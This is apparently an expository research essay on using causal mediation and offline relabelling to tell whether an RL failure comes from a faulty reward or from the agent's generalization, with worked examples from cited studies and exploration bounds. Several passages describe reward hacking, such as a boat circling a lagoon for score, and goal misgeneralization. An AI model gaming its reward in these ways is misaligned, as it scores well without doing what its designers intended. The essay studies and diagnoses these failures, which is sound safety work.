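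The leftover is a *mediated interaction*, an effect that arises only when the cause and the mediator change together. By the formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, it is 0.876 − 0.811 − 0.098 + 0.098, or about 0.066 using unrounded values. One split counts the interaction as direct and the other counts it as indirect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts.

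The calculation leaves out importance correction, which gives more weight to records that the learner would have been more likely to produce than the data source. With exact averages and every action present in both batches, the correction would cancel the influence of the data source in this example. Real batches are finite and may lack some actions.

The interaction can be much bigger than 0.066. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, ran a crossed experiment on simulated robot tasks, though they varied the type of policy instead of the reward. One type, called AIC, chooses how many steps of internal computation to run before each action, while the other always runs one. They trained a policy of each type, used each policy to collect a dataset, and then trained new policies of each type on each dataset.

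On a task of picking up a cube, the one-step learner scored 0.320 with data from the one-step policy. Changing only the learner to AIC raised the score to 0.357, changing only the data raised it to 0.352, and changing both raised it to 0.487. The change in data therefore accounts for 19% of the total improvement with the one-step learner and 78% with the AIC learner. A second task gave a similar pattern. Each policy collected only one dataset, so we can't tell how much the scores would have changed with another dataset from the same policy.

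A treatment can work even when its direct and indirect effects are both zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example by Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug's direct effect is zero because it is useless without the activated proteins, and its indirect effect is zero because the proteins are useless without the drug.

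Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted, can likewise require both a faulty reward and the data that training on it produces. A boat trained to finish the race may never enter the lagoon, in which case its rollouts contain no evidence that circling there scores well, whichever reward function is applied to them. If an agent instead learns from the circling boat's rollouts with the intended reward, that reward gives it no incentive to circle.

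According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. Relabelling data from the early stage would therefore show little difference between the two rewards.

All these calculations have to treat the data as a single block. Each batch in a training run affects the next one, so the batches form a chain of mediators. Daniel and colleagues found 24 valid ways to split a total effect when there are two mediators in a row, and they consider it impractical to compare all the splits with three. A long run has many more batches than that, so assigning a share of the effect to each one would be impractical.

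### Four ways to misread the result

Whether the retraining test blames the reward or the agent's generalization, the data can make the verdict wrong.

The failure may vanish because the new reward led the agent to more informative data. In Monster Gridworld, a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

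Shah and colleagues kept the reward fixed, but suppose the designer had started with too small a penalty for being hit, seen the agent hoard shields in the 25-step version, and retrained it with the full penalty. The second agent might pick up shields sooner, clear the monsters by step 15, and spend the last ten steps of each episode learning that shields are no longer useful. The hoarding would stop and the designer would blame the old penalty, although longer episodes would probably have stopped it too, without any change to the penalty.

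*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if too few training levels distinguish it from the true goal. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

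The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive, and it assumes a fixed mix of levels. In paired runs, two agents can receive the same levels and still differ in how often they reach the part of a level where the two goals call for different actions. Some training methods don't keep the levels the same. The paper recommends one in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. That shortfall depends on the reward function, so changing the reward would also change the levels.

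A failure may also persist because the agent never produced the data on which the rewards differ. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model to decide when an assistant should speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the rest of the group. One reward function rewarded a correct decision, and another gave a bonus if the decision was correct and also depended on the model's written reasoning.

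On some prompts, every sampled answer made the same wrong decision. Both reward functions gave all of these answers 0, so no answer was better than the group average and the model learned nothing from those prompts. Any reward for the decision alone would have had the same result as long as the model kept making the same decision, so seeing the same mistakes under both rewards doesn't show that the reward wasn't the problem. Neither reward clearly improved on the untrained model. On a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 and 0.549 after training with the two rewards, and these differences are within the variation between repeated runs.

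A failure can also persist because it had two causes and the researcher removed only one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the AI can then also generalize badly. If a designer of CoinRun had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall, the agent would run right, past any coin that wasn't at the end. Retrained with the proper reward for the coin, it would still run right, as Langosco and colleagues found. The total effect of correcting the reward would be zero, even though the wrong reward was enough to produce the behaviour.

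Finally, a new failure may appear because the intended reward changed how the agent explores. In the three-action example, the two reward functions are identical in the room behind the exploit. Suppose that room contains two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and the agent starts with no preference between them. The agent has separate parameters for the levers, and the lever's reward is credited only to the choice of lever.

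The agents visit the room equally often in the first batch, but in the second the agent with the proxy reward goes there about three times as often. After two updates, the agent with the proxy reward pulls the good lever 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the agent with the intended reward, so correcting the reward increases wrong pulls. The direct effect is exactly zero, because the two reward functions would teach the same choice of lever on the same data, and the whole difference comes from how much each agent practices.

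This is one reason a correct reward can look worse than a faulty one. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often scored higher on the true reward when they trained on a proxy.

The difference between two runs also depends on when they are compared. In Tree Gridworld, another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The reward is correct throughout. At first, the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster is always better. It then becomes good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and it gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. When the researchers removed the slow regrowth that occurs after every tree is gone, the agent still cut down all the trees and could never recover.

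A proxy reward could distract an agent and keep it unskilled for longer. An agent trained on the corrected reward would become competent sooner, so at some point in training it would have destroyed its forest while the other agent had not. The result of the comparison would therefore depend on when the researcher stopped the runs.

### Which question each effect answers

The total effect measures whether the intended reward would have prevented this failure, with the same environment, algorithm and amount of training. If enough pairs of runs show that it would have, the developer can act on the result without knowing how the change in reward prevented the failure.

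The direct effect measures whether the wrong rewards taught the behaviour or the agent would have learned it from the same experience with correct rewards. Pearl quotes a US court that framed job discrimination in this way, asking whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." How race might affect an applicant's qualifications was a separate question.

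Ngo asks how many rewards in a fixed dataset someone would have to correct, which is a question about the direct effect. Researchers who use the retraining test to sort failures into misspecification and misgeneralization are therefore using a total effect to answer a question about a direct effect.

Pearl's drug example shows that the total effect and the direct effect may both be needed for the same patients. Suppose patients on a drug get headaches and take aspirin. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug, given how people already use aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's direct effect with aspirin and without it.

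### Is the total effect enough for a developer?

There is a good argument that a developer needs only the total effect. The developer chooses a reward function and trains an agent, and the reward affects which data that agent collects. The direct effect describes an agent that learns from proxy rewards on data collected by a different agent with the intended reward, and nobody ships such an agent. The size of the direct effect also depends on whose data the researcher holds fixed. The total effect has one value, describes something the developer can do, and requires only ordinary training runs.

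The argument works for a developer who will train the same agent again in the same way, but developers usually want to apply what they have learned to other setups. The total effect depends on everything that shapes the data, such as episode length, the mix of levels and the amount of exploration, and changing any of these can reverse the conclusion. Pearl makes this point about the birth-control pill. Its total effect on clots varies with how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that carries over between populations. A direct effect measured on one dataset may not carry over to very different data either, as the crossed table shows, but the researcher at least knows which data it refers to.

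The developer may also have an easier fix than a new reward. In the drug example, a manufacturer who could remove the headaches would want to know whether the drug would still work once patients took less aspirin. Similarly, a developer might keep a convenient proxy reward and change the data, for instance by adding levels or making the agent explore more. The total effect of the reward doesn't show whether that would work.

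Robins and Greenland suggest estimating the fraction of the harm that researchers could prevent by controlling the mediator, which is more useful than splitting the effect into shares. Researchers can estimate this fraction even when the cause and the mediator interact so that no experiment can separate the direct and indirect effects. In the three-action example, giving the proxy agent the intended run's data lowers the probability of exploiting from 0.876 to 0.811. That prevents about 8% of the total effect, so the developer should fix the reward. For the levers, giving both agents the same data removes the whole gap, so the developer should leave the reward alone and give the agent more practice in the room. Getting either number from a real system requires training an agent on data that it did not collect.

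## Does putting new reward labels on a fixed dataset isolate the reward?

Offline learning is the most direct way to train an agent on data that it did not collect. A researcher makes two copies of one recorded dataset, writes the proxy reward into one copy and the intended reward into the other, and runs the same offline algorithm on each. This is *relabelling*. For every recorded step, the two copies contain:

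(s, a, r_proxy(s, a), s′) and (s, a, r_intended(s, a), s′)

Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The two runs differ only in the reward throughout training because an offline learner collects no data. The difference between the two trained agents is therefore the controlled direct effect from the previous section, with this dataset as d.

Robotics researchers routinely put new reward labels on a fixed dataset. In one experiment, *Robometer* (2026) labelled the same mixture of expert and noisy robot recordings with a reward only at the end of each recording, with the predictions of one reward model, and with the predictions of another. It then trained the same offline algorithm on each version, keeping everything else identical.

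Lai, Chang and Wu (2024) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when part of a dataset had no rewards, filling the gaps with zeros worked surprisingly well. If zeros can be good enough, something other than the reward must be influencing the learned policy.

### Why offline algorithms stay close to their data

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the basic problem of offline learning with a factory schedule. A job can go to one of three machines. The data include assignments to machine 1, with a reward of −3, and machine 2, with a reward of −5, but none to machine 3. Training lowers the estimates for the first two machines and leaves the third unchanged, so machine 3 looks best when it is actually the worst. An agent that could act would try machine 3 and correct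 its estimate, but an offline learner can't, so the error remains.

The error also spreads, because each state's estimated value depends on the estimated values of the states that follow. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means penalising actions that the data do not cover. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several algorithms that do this in different ways. One of them, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the training objective. If Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward after action a in state s, then:

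penalty = log(sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

Suppose the estimates for the three machines are −3, −5 and 0, and the data contain only the first two, equally often. The first term is 0.05 and the average is −4, so the penalty is 4.05. Lowering the estimate for machine 3 to −6 cuts the penalty to 1.17. Training therefore pushes down the estimates for actions that are missing from the data.

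Pessimism can only help if the data contain something worth staying close to. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual coverage condition:

largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all states and actions, < ∞

Here d*(s, a) is how often the best policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often that step occurs in the data. The ratio is finite only if the data include every step the best policy takes.

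In the row of five squares, the best policy always steps right, so half its decisions are "right from square 3" and half are "right from square 4". In data from the agent that steps right 90% of the time, "right from square 4" makes up 40.5% of decisions, so the largest ratio is 0.5 / 0.405, or about 1.2. If the agent stepped right only 10% of the time, that share would be 0.5% and the ratio would be 100. If it always stepped left, the ratio would be infinite. A ratio of 100 satisfies the condition, but the learner would need far more data to estimate the value of stepping right from square 4 well.

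For paired runs, the condition has to hold for both rewards, because they usually have different best policies and a dataset may cover one but omit the other. Lai and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own method under the broader assumption that there is enough data about every policy under consideration.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In 2023, Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones. They made three versions of each dataset: one with every reward set to zero, one with random rewards between 0 and 1, and one with the true rewards negated. Using five offline algorithms, they trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to choose settings.

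Two of the five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. CQL and IQL are popular in practice, and IQL has no explicit pessimism but learns values only from recorded actions. The fifth, the decision transformer, learns to predict the next action in a recording with a given total reward, rather than maximising reward directly.

One set of experiments used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the running halfcheetah. The true reward is mainly for moving forward quickly, and the hopper and walker2d also earn reward for staying upright. Each robot's datasets differ in quality: "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" data from both partly trained and expert policies. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and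 an expert gets 100.

Before training with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the recorded moments when the hopper or walker falls. They also trained agents with the true reward on these trimmed data, which gives the strictest comparison. The table shows ATAC's scores. For every reward, ATAC trained on the trimmed data for hopper and walker2d; the halfcheetah data needed no trimming. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, used the original data.

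| Dataset | Average in data | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.3 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
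| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The negated reward penalizes the hopper for staying upright and moving forward. The agent trained with it on the medium data still did both, and scored twice the average score of the recordings it learned from. On expert data, the reward labels made almost no difference.

The reward did matter in the last two rows. On the medium-replay data, the hopper scored 99.4 with the true reward and between 48 and 77 with the false ones. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored below the data's average with every false reward.

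The trimming also affected the results. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and the original data, 2.1 with the true reward and the trimmed data, and 2.0 with zero rewards and the trimmed data. The collapse therefore came from removing the falls. Comparing only the first and last scores would wrongly attribute it to the labels, a mistake that is easy to make with the retraining test and that using a fixed dataset was meant to prevent.

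Li and colleagues also tuned one or two settings separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the values that scored best on the true reward. This gave the agents trained on false rewards a little information about the true one. A diagnostic comparison of two rewards should use the same settings for both.

The other set of experiments used 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 110 recordings, 10 from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise. On the peg task, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zeros, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated ones. The reward mattered more on some other tasks. When the arm had to insert its hand into a hole, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward and 36% with zeros.

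Earlier in 2023, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had run a similar check because they wanted to know which datasets could show whether a learned reward was any good. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and reported results for 17 D4RL tasks using an algorithm called AWR. On hopper-medium, the agent scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the constant average and 964 with zeros. (These are raw scores, not the 0-to-100 scale.)

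In the mazes, the reward was essential. The task is to move a ball to one particular target, but the recordings show it travelling between randomly chosen places, so only the reward can identify the target. On the medium-sized maze, AWR scored 134.6 with the true reward, 30.5 with the average reward and 34.5 with zero reward.

Shin and colleagues attributed the results on expert data to imitation and showed that AWR reduces to behaviour cloning when every reward is zero. But imitation can't explain why the hopper did much better than the data it learned from.

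### How the survival instinct works

Li and colleagues explain the extra performance with a small grid world, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, -1 for touching lava and -0.01 for every other step. Of the dataset's 500 episodes, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 run into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there for the remaining steps.

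Behaviour cloning copies the more common route, runs into the lava and earns −1.19. PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm, reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible total, whether its training rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. It subtracts β/√n from the value of each recorded action, where β sets the strength of the pessimism and n is how often the data contain that action at that point. Anything missing from the data gets the lowest possible value, which is −β(20 − h + 1) − 1 at step h when rewards are zero.

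For illustration, let β be 1 and suppose the bad route reaches the lava after five steps. Every label is zero, so only the penalties count:

- The route to the key has 20 recorded steps, each of which costs at most 1/√100 = 0.1. Its total is no worse than −2.
- The route to the lava has five recorded steps, each of which costs about 1/√400 = 0.05. At step 6 the data run out, and the lowest possible value is −15 − 1 = −16. Its total is about −16.25.

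PEVI therefore takes the route to the key, without any information about keys or lava. Random labels cannot reverse this choice, because even if every step towards the lava earned 1 and every step towards the key earned 0, the lava route would total about −11.25 and the key route about −2.

Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data approximately solves a constrained problem:

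maximise the labelled reward, subject to never leaving the data

The constraint covers the whole episode. Behaviour cloning also picks recorded actions, but only one step at a time, so it can follow a recording until the recording ends.

Staying within the data produces good behaviour only if the data have what the paper calls *positive data bias*, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and does well on the labels also does well on the true reward. The grid-world data have this bias because only the good episodes last all 20 steps. Expert data have it because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert.

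This explains the pattern across the robots. A hopper's recording ends when it falls, so the long recordings are the good ones, and trimming the final moment makes falling lead out of the data. If the fall stayed in, the learner could treat it as a safe state, so the researchers removed it. A halfcheetah's recording always lasts 1,000 steps, so slow running lasts as long as fast running and only the reward can separate them. The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, so the learner again needs the reward to choose among them.

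The way data are recorded can create or remove this bias. For the Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues ended each recording with a success signal when the arm reached its goal, which the algorithm treats as surviving indefinitely. The original Meta-World runs every recording for 500 steps, successful or not, and they note that its data generally lack the bias.

A 2025 study of factory scheduling by van Remmerden and colleagues fits this account. Building a schedule always takes one step per operation, so good and bad schedules take the same number of steps. Using the correct reward, they found that data from a random scheduler trained better policies than data from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms, because the random data covered more of the possible actions. Broader coverage gives the reward more influence over the learned policy.

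On D4RL, different rewards can still lead to similar policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning a reward from human comparisons, using IQL to train policies on 12 relabelled D4RL datasets. The methods differed in how well they predicted the comparisons, but the policies performed about equally well, and close to policies trained with the true reward. The paper leaves the interplay between reward learning and policy learning to future work, so it is unclear whether the results were similar because of the data or because the learned rewards were all good enough.

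Li and colleagues regard sensitivity to the reward as a drawback of diverse data, because developers often have imperfect rewards. The same sensitivity makes the experiment informative for a researcher who wants to know whether a reward caused a failure.

### When no difference means nothing

Two agents trained on the same dataset with different reward labels may misbehave in the same way because the data leads to that behavior under either set of labels. Matching misbehavior therefore isn't enough to rule out a problem with the reward and conclude that the agents misgeneralized.

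The researcher can check this by running the same algorithm on the same data with deliberately wrong rewards. Li and colleagues turn the check into a score:

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J* is an estimate of the best achievable return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained with the three false rewards. The score is 1 if the lowest of these three returns is zero, and it rises as that return approaches J*.

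With J* set at 100, the ATAC scores above give these results:

- For hopper-medium, the worst score is 91.5, so the bias is 100 / 8.5, or about 11.8.
- For hopper-medium-replay, the worst score is 48.1, so the bias is about 1.9.
- For halfcheetah-medium-expert, the worst score is 41.0, so the bias is about 1.7.
- For walker2d-expert, the worst score is 107.1, which is more than J*. The denominator is zero and the bias is infinite.

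The score depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the same halfcheetah-medium-expert recordings, the decision transformer's worst score was 78.3, which gives a bias of 4.6.

However, a low score with a false reward doesn't guarantee that the reward matters. On hopper-random, ATAC's worst score with a false reward was 18.4, which gives a bias of only 1.2, but the true reward gave 18.8. The labels made little difference, and the data weren't good enough to produce a strong policy with any of them.

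Comparing the false rewards with the true one is more useful for diagnosis. Shin and colleagues do this with a degradation percentage. They take the true reward's lead over the best score among the constant rewards and a random policy, and divide it by the true reward's lead over the worst of those scores. For the medium-sized maze, the true reward scored 134.6, while the best of the other scores was 44.8 and the worst 30.5, so the degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. For hopper-medium it is zero.

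Even this measure can mislead if the learner fails with every reward. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored 468 with the true reward, 511 with the average reward and 493 with zero reward, so the degradation was zero. But AWR scored about 4,100 on the medium data, so it was learning badly on the expert data whatever the labels were. The similar scores on the expert data are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the reward.

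A convincing null result therefore needs two controls. An agent trained with a suitable reward on the same data must succeed at the task, and agents trained with false rewards must behave differently from that agent. If both hold, and the proxy and intended rewards still produce the same failure, the choice between those two rewards probably didn't cause the failure on these data.

The survival instinct can also preserve the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against a user's intentions, and that new labels may not correct this. For example, in a dataset collected from the circling boat late in training, nearly every rollout might go round the lagoon and none might finish the race. If a researcher relabels these data with a reward for finishing, steering out of the lagoon still means leaving the data, so a pessimistic learner would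 probably go on circling. The researcher would then conclude that the score did not cause the circling, even though the boat collected those data because it had been trained on the score.

### What the data do not contain

Relabelling also fails to reveal behaviour that depends on discovering something new, because the learner cannot explore. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the recorded policy never visits a state that the best policy would, no algorithm can reliably improve there. If the boat's recordings never enter the lagoon, relabelling them with the game score would probably show only a small difference between the rewards, even though an online agent trained on that score might find the lagoon and stay there.

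An agent can still learn a behaviour that no single recording shows in full. Shin and colleagues trained an agent on an existing D4RL dataset of movements between random points in an open maze, using a reward learned from human comparisons of short clips. The agent learned to circle the maze anticlockwise continuously, although no recording contained a full circuit. The algorithm joined pieces of different recordings.

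They got a similar result with a pole on a cart, using 1,000 recordings of random actions. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 after training. Training on relabelled data can therefore produce an exploit that combines recorded moves, but generally not one that needs an unrecorded state or action.

Relabelling also changes the learning algorithm. If the original failure came from PPO, the relabelling experiment tests a pessimistic offline algorithm instead, which has its own tendency to stay near the data. Because the states and actions are fixed, the comparison isolates the effect of the reward on that algorithm, but the reward may affect PPO differently.

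The choice of dataset matters too. Relabelling the data from both runs with both rewards fills in the crossed table from the previous section for a real system. The measured effect of the reward may well differ between the two datasets, because each covers mainly what its agent learned to do under its own reward.

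## Can the data be collected without favouring either reward?

Zhang, Ma and Singla (*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) point out that an agent that collects data for one task may neglect regions that matter only to another. A fairer comparison of two rewards would use data from an agent that pursued neither.

The simplest agent that favours neither reward acts at random. But if reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent gets there about once in a million episodes, and the dataset will probably contain no episode that reaches it.

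### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents a method with a guarantee. In the *exploration phase*, the agent acts in the environment and records states and actions without receiving any reward. In the *planning phase*, an algorithm receives a reward function and must find a good policy for it using only the recorded data.

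The exploration phase does use rewards, but they are invented ones that only serve to spread the agent around:

1. Pick a state s and a step h of the episode. Define a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 for everything else.
2. Run an existing learning algorithm on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and keep all the policies it passes through. Change each of them so that it picks a random action on reaching s at step h.
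3. Do the same for every other state and step, and pool the policies.
4. Draw a policy at random from the pool, play one episode with it and record the states and actions. Repeat this many times to build the dataset.

In the planning phase, the algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, separately for each step:

estimated probability of s′ after action a in state s = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

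It then computes a policy that earns a high total in this estimated environment under whichever reward function it received.

In the row of five squares, some policies in the pool would head for square 2 and others for square 4, and each would try both directions on arrival. The data would cover both ends of the row, whichever end held the reward.

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy can gather much data about them, so Jin and colleagues concentrate on *significant* states, which at least one policy can reach at a given step with probability δ or more. Suppose there are S states, H steps per episode and a reward of at most 1 per step. Ignoring the other states then reduces the total reward by at most about S × H² × δ. If the researcher will accept a total within ε of the best possible, setting δ to ε/(2SH²) keeps this loss to ε/2.

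For significant states, and with A actions to choose from, the data satisfy this condition at every step:

d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH, for every policy

As in the previous section's coverage condition, d is a frequency under the policy and μ is a frequency in the data. That condition concerned only the best policy for one reward, whereas this one covers the best policies for the proxy, the intended reward and any reward defined later.

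The number of episodes needed for exploration is at most:

c × [H⁵S²Aι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³ / ε], where ι = log(SAH / (pε))

Here c is a constant and p is the acceptable probability that the method fails. After that many episodes, the planner can find a policy within ε of the best for any number of reward functions, without new data. The researcher may choose each reward after seeing the results of the last one. This works because the dataset is needed only to estimate how the environment behaves. Once the estimated probabilities are accurate enough, the planner can predict any policy's total reward under any reward function.

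### What the guarantee costs

In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, an ε of 0.1 is 1% of the highest possible total reward. Without c and the logarithms, the first term of the bound is then 4 billion episodes and the second is 4 trillion. The second term alone amounts to about 200,000 times as many steps as Langosco and colleagues used to train an agent on CoinRun. Theorists call it lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but in this example it is the larger term until ε falls to about 0.0001. The bound covers the worst case, so the method may need far fewer episodes on a particular problem.

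Some of the extra data is unavoidable. An algorithm that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probability of every next state, because a reward could depend on any of them, whereas for one known reward it only has to learn how good each action is. Jin and colleagues proved that this raises the minimum number of episodes by a factor of S. Ridel and Cohen (2026) later showed in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the minimum is S²AH³/ε², up to constants and logarithms, for environments whose behaviour can change from step to step. An existing algorithm by Ménard and colleagues achieves this minimum.

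A paired comparison involves only two rewards, so it can require less data. Zhang, Ma and Singla showed that the data required to prepare for N tasks need only grow with the logarithm of N. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the main term to SAH³/ε², the same as for a single reward known in advance. Their guarantee requires rewards chosen independently of the data, so a researcher who wrote the intended reward after studying the exploration data would need the version that requires more data.

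The table applies the bounds to the small environment above, again without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Rewards covered | Main term (episodes) | Second term (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any | 4 billion | 4 trillion |
| Ridel and Cohen | Any | 40 million | 40 million |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | A limited set, fixed in advance | 4 million | 26 trillion |
| Ridel and Cohen | A limited set, fixed in advance | 4 million | 40 million |

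At this accuracy, the second term cancels most of the saving from having only two rewards.

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they don't help with a game like CoinRun, where almost every screen is a new state. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) removes that dependence under the strong assumption that the rewards and the environment's transition probabilities are both linear functions of d known features. About d³H⁶/ε² episodes are then enough, however many states there are.

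They also proved that under a weaker assumption, where only the best policy's value estimates are linear in the features, reward-free exploration can need exponentially many episodes, even in an environment without randomness. Learning from a known reward needs only a polynomial number in that case.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation*, extended the guarantees to broader classes of functions, though these classes still have to satisfy technical conditions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary neural-network features can create false confidence, so the evidence for neural networks has to come from experiments.

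### Collect, relabel, learn

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, ran such experiments on simulated robots. In their framework, ExORL, an agent collects data without any task reward, the researchers label the data with the reward of a chosen task, and an offline algorithm learns from the labelled data.

They compared nine ways of collecting the data. One acted at random. Three rewarded the agent for reaching situations that a neural network predicted badly, two for spreading its visits widely over the possible states, and three for acquiring a varied set of skills. Each method usually ran for a million steps. The five learning algorithms were behaviour cloning, three algorithms designed for offline learning (CQL, CRR and TD3+BC) and TD3, an ordinary off-policy algorithm with no mechanism to keep it close to the data.

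Plain TD3 usually did best on the exploratory data, whereas TD3+BC did better than TD3 on data that an agent had collected while learning a task. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the exploratory data were varied enough for TD3 to work without safeguards like those in TD3+BC. This is useful for paired runs because a pessimistic learner's survival instinct can hide the effect of the reward. With broad data, researchers can use a learner with a weaker pull towards the recorded behaviour.

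Yarats and colleagues also tested data collected while training on one of the rewards. They trained a two-legged robot to stand, then relabelled all the data from that training for standing, walking, running and flipping. Exploratory data gave scores 106% higher than these data on average across the four tasks. In another test, data from a cheetah-like robot learning to run forwards worked well for running forwards but not for running backwards, and adding an exploration bonus to the running reward didn't fix this.

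If the proxy reward were for running forwards and the intended reward for running backwards, relabelling the proxy run's data would make the intended reward look hard to learn, when the problem was the data. Yarats and colleagues found that researchers don't need to replace all of the data, because on the new tasks TD3 did almost as well when exploratory episodes made up a quarter of the dataset as when they made up all of it.

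Exploration without a reward has its own biases, so data that favour neither reward by design can still suit one of them better. When the task was to reach a point with a robot arm, data from random actions beat data from all the exploration methods, because those methods drove the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. The cheetah also ran much more slowly than a well-trained agent would, which Yarats and colleagues attribute to too little data from fast running.

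Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) did a similar study in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with datasets of five million steps and one offline algorithm, a variant of CRR. They used several kinds of curiosity, which reward an agent for reaching states it cannot yet predict. The table shows scores out of 1,000 for offline agents trained on data from three sources. The "harder" version of the catching task has a narrower range of starting positions and a sparser reward.

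| Task | Best exploration method | Random actions | Agent learning the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, harder | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Reach a small target | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Two-legged robot: stand | 627 | 298 | 993 |
| Two-legged robot: walk | 456 | 147 | 980 |

Exploratory data was nearly as good as task-specific data on most tasks, but it failed on the two-legged robot. Yarats and colleagues had almost solved standing and walking with a fifth as much data. The learning algorithm may explain some of the gap, since they found CRR weaker than TD3 on exploratory data, but neither study tested this. The scores in the first column are also optimistic, because they come from the best method for each task, chosen after the fact. On a harder version of the small-target reaching task, the best method scored 962, while the method with the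 best average across tasks scored 411.

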